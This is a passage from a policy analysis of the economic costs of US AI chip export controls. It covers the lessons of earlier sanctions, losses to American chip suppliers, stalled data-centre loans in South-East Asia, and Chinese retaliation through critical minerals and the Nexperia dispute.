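A better exemption would let approved hospitals and universities buy a small number of chips each year without a separate licence for every order. Buyers could resell the chips, and a few thousand orders of 16 could fill a large data centre. Inspectors could reduce this risk by periodically checking that the buyers still had the chips, although Beijing would have to let the inspectors in.

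### Which findings carry over

The estimates of lost growth and extra deaths should not be applied to chip controls. They come largely from poorer countries that lost aid, export income or access to foreign banks, and the chip rules take none of these away from China. For the same reason, the first three years of sanctions are a poor guide to the first years of the controls. Infant mortality rose quickly in sanctioned countries because families were already struggling to meet basic needs.

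The evidence about who goes without does carry over to chip controls. Pintor and colleagues report that in Iran and in Serbia and Montenegro, governments under sanctions may have changed subsidies in ways that favoured well-connected drug companies. If chips remain scarce in China, county hospitals and provincial universities will probably get them last. Exemptions will do little to change this unless small buyers can use them without hiring a lawyer.

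## What suppliers and other countries lose

Chip controls take customers away from American companies, and countries that had no say in the rules bear some of the economic cost. Economists have measured similar losses among the countries that sanctioned Russia.

### Exports lost by the countries that sanctioned Russia

In *Friendly Fire* (2020), Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz estimated the trade lost after the 2014 dispute over Ukraine between Russia and 37 other countries. Western governments restricted lending to Russian banks and sales of arms and oil equipment to Russia. Russia responded in August 2014 by banning imports of most Western food. Crozet and Hinz compared actual trade with the predictions of a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other lasting features. The countries that sanctioned Russia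 bore a little under half of the total loss.

Western farmers lost sales because Russia closed its market to them. But most of the exports the West lost were goods that Russia had not banned, and Western companies could still lawfully sell many of them. Exporters often need a bank to guarantee that a foreign buyer will pay, and sanctions on Russian banks made these guarantees harder to get. Crozet and Hinz found in French customs records that this disruption played an important part in the decline, and that consumer boycotts and a general fear of doing business in Russia did not explain it.

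A list of banned goods is therefore a poor guide to what a sender will lose. If chip controls work the same way, some of the damage should appear in banks' lending decisions and in trade that the rules still allow.

### American suppliers with blacklisted customers

The most detailed estimate of the cost to American firms comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) identified American companies whose Chinese customers had been added to the Entity List or a similar blacklist, and compared them with similar-sized companies in the same industry that also exported to China.

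They first looked at share prices, using

*abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from wider market movements*

Over roughly the twenty days after an announcement, suppliers in the study had an average abnormal return of −2.5 per cent. A supplier would have that return if its shares fell by 4 per cent when the wider market would have lowered them by 1.5 per cent. The average loss was $857 million per supplier and the total was $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers worth an average of $34 billion each.

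The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not lost sales. Investors may have overreacted, or reacted to other bad news about China that arrived in the same weeks. But the companies' accounts also showed that revenue, profits, employment and bank lending fell relative to similar firms, although capital spending held steady.

Suppliers also gave up customers that Washington had not blacklisted. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the researchers' summary of their own work, reports that affected suppliers became 50 to 75 per cent more likely to end a relationship with any customer in China and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one or be listed next. The researchers found no sign that these suppliers won replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries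 over the next three years. The blacklisted Chinese firms turned to Chinese suppliers and bought more from their existing suppliers elsewhere, whose revenues rose.

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, the February 2025 revision of the study, keeps the $130 billion estimate. But it mostly covers the years before the AI chip rules, when a typical affected supplier sold components to a company such as Huawei. A firm that has designed a radio part for one phone maker may struggle to sell it to anyone else.

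The losses were also too concentrated to show up in national trade figures. *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, 2024) matched the American control list to detailed customs codes and found no fall in exports of controlled goods to China between 2017 and 2021 compared with exports to other countries. China's retaliatory tariffs did reduce American exports. Customs codes are broader than the control list, so growing sales of permitted goods could hide a fall in restricted ones. But the result would also fit a case in which certain suppliers lost heavily while other American exporters kept selling. Only 0.72 per cent of American exports to China in 2022 needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

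### Whether lost sales mean less research

Chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so critics argue that controls weaken the companies whose lead they are meant to protect. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, by a Washington think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, puts numbers on this argument. Its main scenario is a complete end to American chip sales in China, far beyond anything Washington has imposed. The calculation is simple:

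*lost sales = Chinese demand for chips × American share of that demand*

China bought about $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American firms supplied 50.7 per cent of them. If they lost all of these sales, their revenue would fall by $77 billion in the first year. American chipmakers spend 17.7 per cent of revenue on research, so ITIF assumes that research spending would fall by the same share of the lost sales.

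| Scenario | American sales lost | Research spending lost | Chinese firms' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese sales end | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Half end | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion |
| A quarter end | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Entity List only (a tenth) | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion |

The model assumes that American firms could not sell the same chips to other buyers. It also assumes that the United States would let foreign companies make the lost sales, which it divides among them by current market share. South Korean companies, which make much of the world's memory, would gain $20.6 billion, more than twice as much as Chinese companies. The second assumption is wrong for AI chips, because American rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

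In *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, examined what had actually happened at leading chip companies and found no sign that the controls had done large-scale harm to their innovation. ITIF and CSIS could both be right, because a company that raised its research budget by 10 per cent might have raised it by 12 without the controls. The CSIS study also covers a period when demand for AI was soaring and the American government was subsidising chip factories, either of which could have hidden a modest loss.

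ITIF's donors include technology companies, and its model relies on figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby group. CSIS takes money from companies and governments. Crosignani and colleagues work for the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. Deseatnicov and colleagues received Japanese public research grants and support from a Russian state university. ITIF's commercial interest is the clearest, but its arithmetic is open, so anyone can change the assumptions.

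### How the AI boom replaced Chinese buyers

Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival in AI chips, have disclosed their losses. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It told investors that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD expected the same restriction to cost it about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025.

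Other customers more than made up for Nvidia's lost H20 sales within six months. Those sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia's total revenue rose from $44.1 billion to $57 billion over the same period, so sales of its other products grew by more than $17 billion. Beijing caused some of the drop in H20 sales by discouraging companies from buying the chip.

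Nvidia's experience is almost the opposite of what Crosignani and colleagues found. The suppliers they studied had no other buyers waiting, while every large cloud company wanted more Nvidia chips than it could get. Demand from the AI boom has therefore replaced Nvidia's Chinese demand, but we can infer little from this about firms that make tools for Chinese chip factories or parts for Chinese phones.

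The controls may have cost Nvidia money even though its sales grew elsewhere. If it could have produced enough chips for everyone, it would have sold to both American and Chinese customers. The cost depends on whether its suppliers had spare capacity.

### Where a blocked chip goes

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips. Buyers outside China would take all of them at $30,000 each, and Chinese buyers want another 20. Without controls, the extra demand pushes the price to $32,000, and Nvidia sells 20 chips to China and 80 to everyone else. With controls, it sells all 100 outside China at $30,000. Nvidia loses $200,000, or about 6 per cent of its revenue, while the other buyers get 20 more chips and pay $2,000 less for each.

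If Nvidia's suppliers could make 120 chips or more, Nvidia would lose all 20 Chinese sales to the same ban, worth $600,000 at the lower price, and other buyers would get no extra chips. Chip factories were already short of capacity in 2026, so the first version is closer to the truth.

When export controls block a sale, the chip that another customer gets instead is often a different one. Nvidia wrote off a lot of H20 stock because it couldn't easily sell those chips to customers who could buy better ones. It can use future factory time and memory to make other chips, but they take months to produce.

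The richest customers are likely to get most of the extra supply. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A university in Brazil may gain a little if these companies have more machines to rent out, but it won't necessarily find chips easier to buy.

Inside China, the controls have the reverse effect on other industries. When Chinese designers can't buy foreign AI chips or have their own made in Taiwan, they need more production from SMIC. Garcia Herrero (2026) points out in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that they then compete for SMIC's limited capacity with companies that make chips for phones and cars. Some of the shortage could therefore affect car buyers, including those in countries that import Chinese cars.

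The long-run cost to suppliers is also hard to judge during a boom. Once factories catch up with demand, lost Chinese sales will again mean idle production lines or lower prices, and by then Huawei may be competing for the customers who replaced Chinese buyers.

### Licences for South-East Asia and Brazil

The Diffusion Rule would have affected many countries besides China. Only eighteen close partners were in the top tier, and even NATO members such as Poland and Portugal would have faced limits. The United States never enforced the rule, so researchers have no results to measure. But governments outside the top tier learned that their AI plans depended on how the United States classified them.

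The November 2026 licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is narrower, but exporters must comply with it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. American-owned buyers are exempt, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can keep importing chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence.

Shipments slowed almost at once. According to Nanos and colleagues, the South Korean newspaper Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship machines already on order. Sellers who wait for a licence are obeying the rule. They overcomply only if they also refuse exempt buyers or uses that need no licence, and it is unclear from the reports whether these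 sellers did.

South-East Asia's data centres are vulnerable because many serve China. Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, estimates that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in the four countries has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the share is above 45 per cent in Malaysia and Thailand. The four-country share would be 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese, which is unlikely. Such tenants brought investment to the region partly because American controls had pushed them out of China, so the region is losing business that earlier rules helped to create.

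Americans own some of the assets at risk. US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-centre operators, and Garcia Herrero reports that all the owners are considering a sale. Bridge Data Centres, one of the biggest operators, belongs to the American firm Bain Capital and depends heavily on ByteDance. A fall in Bridge's value would hurt investors in the United States, which wrote the rule.

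Governments in the region have been careful not to defend the trade Washington objects to. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Experts consulted for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) saw a risk to the region's reputation, but also a chance to improve its oversight. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group.

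Local operators could lose even if Washington relaxed its policy. Rhodium Group describes a possible deal in which Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only from the big American cloud companies. Johor's independent data centres would then not get their tenants back, although China would regain its computing power.

### Loans that stalled

Data-centre operators in South-East Asia borrow from banks to build, unlike large American cloud companies, which can pay for much of their construction from profits. A bank that lends against a future data centre needs to know that the chips will arrive.

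In September 2026 Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company that Nvidia and Nokia are helping to develop, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion. *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank are now asking whether Zankore can lawfully import and use the chips. The banks' search for other lenders to share the loan has stalled, and Zankore has not drawn any of it. AsiaOne also reports that lenders are questioning a project in South Korea, where the Californian company PaleBlueDot plans to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not among the five countries, so the lenders' concern there is the rule on remote access.

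In late November, Bloomberg counted four delayed or troubled loans worth $7.8 billion, none of which had been cancelled (summarised in Faisal (2026), *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). Before the rule took effect, Citi and JPMorgan had added terms about American chip controls to a loan for Bridge (Dina (2026), *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*).

A large amount of money is at stake, but lending has not yet collapsed. Asia-Pacific data-centre companies had borrowed $36.9 billion in 2026 by 2 December, 45 per cent more than in 2025. Nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total reflects the strength of the boom before the rule and doesn't show how well it has survived since. The four troubled loans equal about a fifth of that total.

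Natixis counts only $3.6 billion of the $48 billion lent to South-East Asian data centres since 2023, or less than 8 per cent, as loans to projects that earn more than 80 per cent of their revenue from China. But Chinese owners and tenants account for about a third of capacity by Garcia Herrero's main estimate, and she attributes the low loan figure to scarce data. Natixis also has a stake in how investors see the danger, because it is one of Zankore's lenders.

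Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that a data-centre operator that loses a major tenant may still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction and interest. Interest on a $500 million loan at 8 per cent would be $40 million a year. South-East Asian banks have provided 31 per cent of the region's syndicated data-centre loans, more than European or Chinese banks, so widespread defaults would hurt local lenders first. Nvidia has offered some borrowers guarantees and promised to rent computing capacity from them, which moves part of the risk back to the supplier.

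Crozet and Hinz's finding about trade finance fits this situation well. Zankore may turn out to be a lawful buyer, but its banks can't be sure yet, and the delay costs it money either way.

### China's countermeasures

China can do much more harm to the countries that sanction it than a weak target can, and it has linked several of its measures to American technology controls. In 2023, months after the first chip rules, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American memory maker. Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips to China, according to ITIF.

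China also makes nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, which goes into radar, LEDs and power electronics, and more than half the world's germanium, which goes into fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses. It began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023. In December 2024, one day after Washington announced a large package of chip controls, Beijing banned the sale to the United States of both metals and of antimony, which goes into flame retardants and ammunition.

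The economic damage from such a ban can be small. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would lower American GDP by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent. American buyers also got around the ban, much as Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips had done. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped after the ban began, although neither country mines much of it.

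China's restrictions on rare-earth magnets did more visible harm. China began requiring export licenses for them in April 2025, and by May its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier. Ford closed its Explorer factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. These stoppages show that Beijing can disrupt factories abroad, but they don't count as harm from chip controls, because Beijing was responding to American tariffs.

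The cause is clearer for the rare-earth rules that China announced in October 2025, ten days after the United States extended the Entity List to listed firms' subsidiaries. The Busan truce suspended most of China's rules within weeks, so their main cost was probably the money that nervous buyers spent on stockpiling.

Even a small dependence can stop production, because a factory can't replace a missing material with more of another. More than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use comes from China, which also holds some 90 per cent of the rare earths they need (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). The congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns in *Chained to China* (2025) that China is building so much capacity for older types of chips that it could drive competitors out of business and leave the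 United States dependent on Chinese supply.

China's commerce ministry threatened more countermeasures the day after the November 2026 rule appeared and said the American curbs endangered the global supply of chips (Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. If so, Beijing's threats would restrain American controls without interrupting any carmaker's production.

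### How a dispute over Nexperia stopped car factories

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that switch currents on and off. Many cost a few cents, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List, and in September 2025 a new US ownership rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia. It said it feared the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Dutch court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package about 70 per cent of the company's chips.

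Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and several European manufacturers warned that they might have to do the same. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government then suspended its order.

American policy was only one cause of the shortage, along with decisions by the Dutch and Chinese governments. The American rule involved was the Entity List, not the thresholds for AI chips. But none of the three governments was trying to stop Honda from building cars in Mexico, and Honda's workers there had no connection with the dispute over Chinese technology.

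### How much a wider rupture would cost each side

The same kind of damage could spread much further if the dispute disrupted the supply of ordinary chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled a crisis in Taiwan and a separation of the two economies.

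Such tables are useful because companies often buy chips inside other products. Suppose a manufacturer spends $5 on chips and $50 on electronic parts, and chips make up a fifth of the cost of those parts. The manufacturer depends on $15 of chips, three times what it buys directly. China's factories assemble a large share of the world's electronics. This probably explains much of China's greater exposure, and it also means that foreign customers would share the loss if those factories stopped.

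Epoch AI's ratio is more useful for judging a full break in trade than for judging the present AI chip controls, which still let Chinese factories buy foreign processors and memory for cars and washing machines. The ratio also can't show which government would give in first, because a country can suffer 2.7 times the damage and still be more willing to bear it.

### Which of these losses sanctions predict

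Past sanctions are a good guide to how harm from export controls spreads to lawful business. French exporters lost lawful sales to Russia, and American suppliers dropped Chinese customers that were not blacklisted. Zankore's stalled loan fits this pattern. A government that wants to limit this damage could quickly tell banks which projects are lawful, since a clear refusal may harm a borrower less than a year of uncertainty would.

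Past targeted sanctions are a poor guide to what chip sellers lose from export controls. We would have expected lasting losses at Nvidia based on studies of Russia and the Entity List, but it found other buyers almost immediately because AI chips were scarce. It will lose that protection once the shortage ends.

A forecast based on most sanctions would also underestimate retaliation for chip controls. As Crosignani and colleagues note, sanctions usually fall on small countries or a few individuals, which limits the damage to American firms. Russia's food ban hurt European farmers, but they could sell much of their produce elsewhere. China supplies magnets and ten-cent chips, and a carmaker that runs out of either has to stop work until it finds more.
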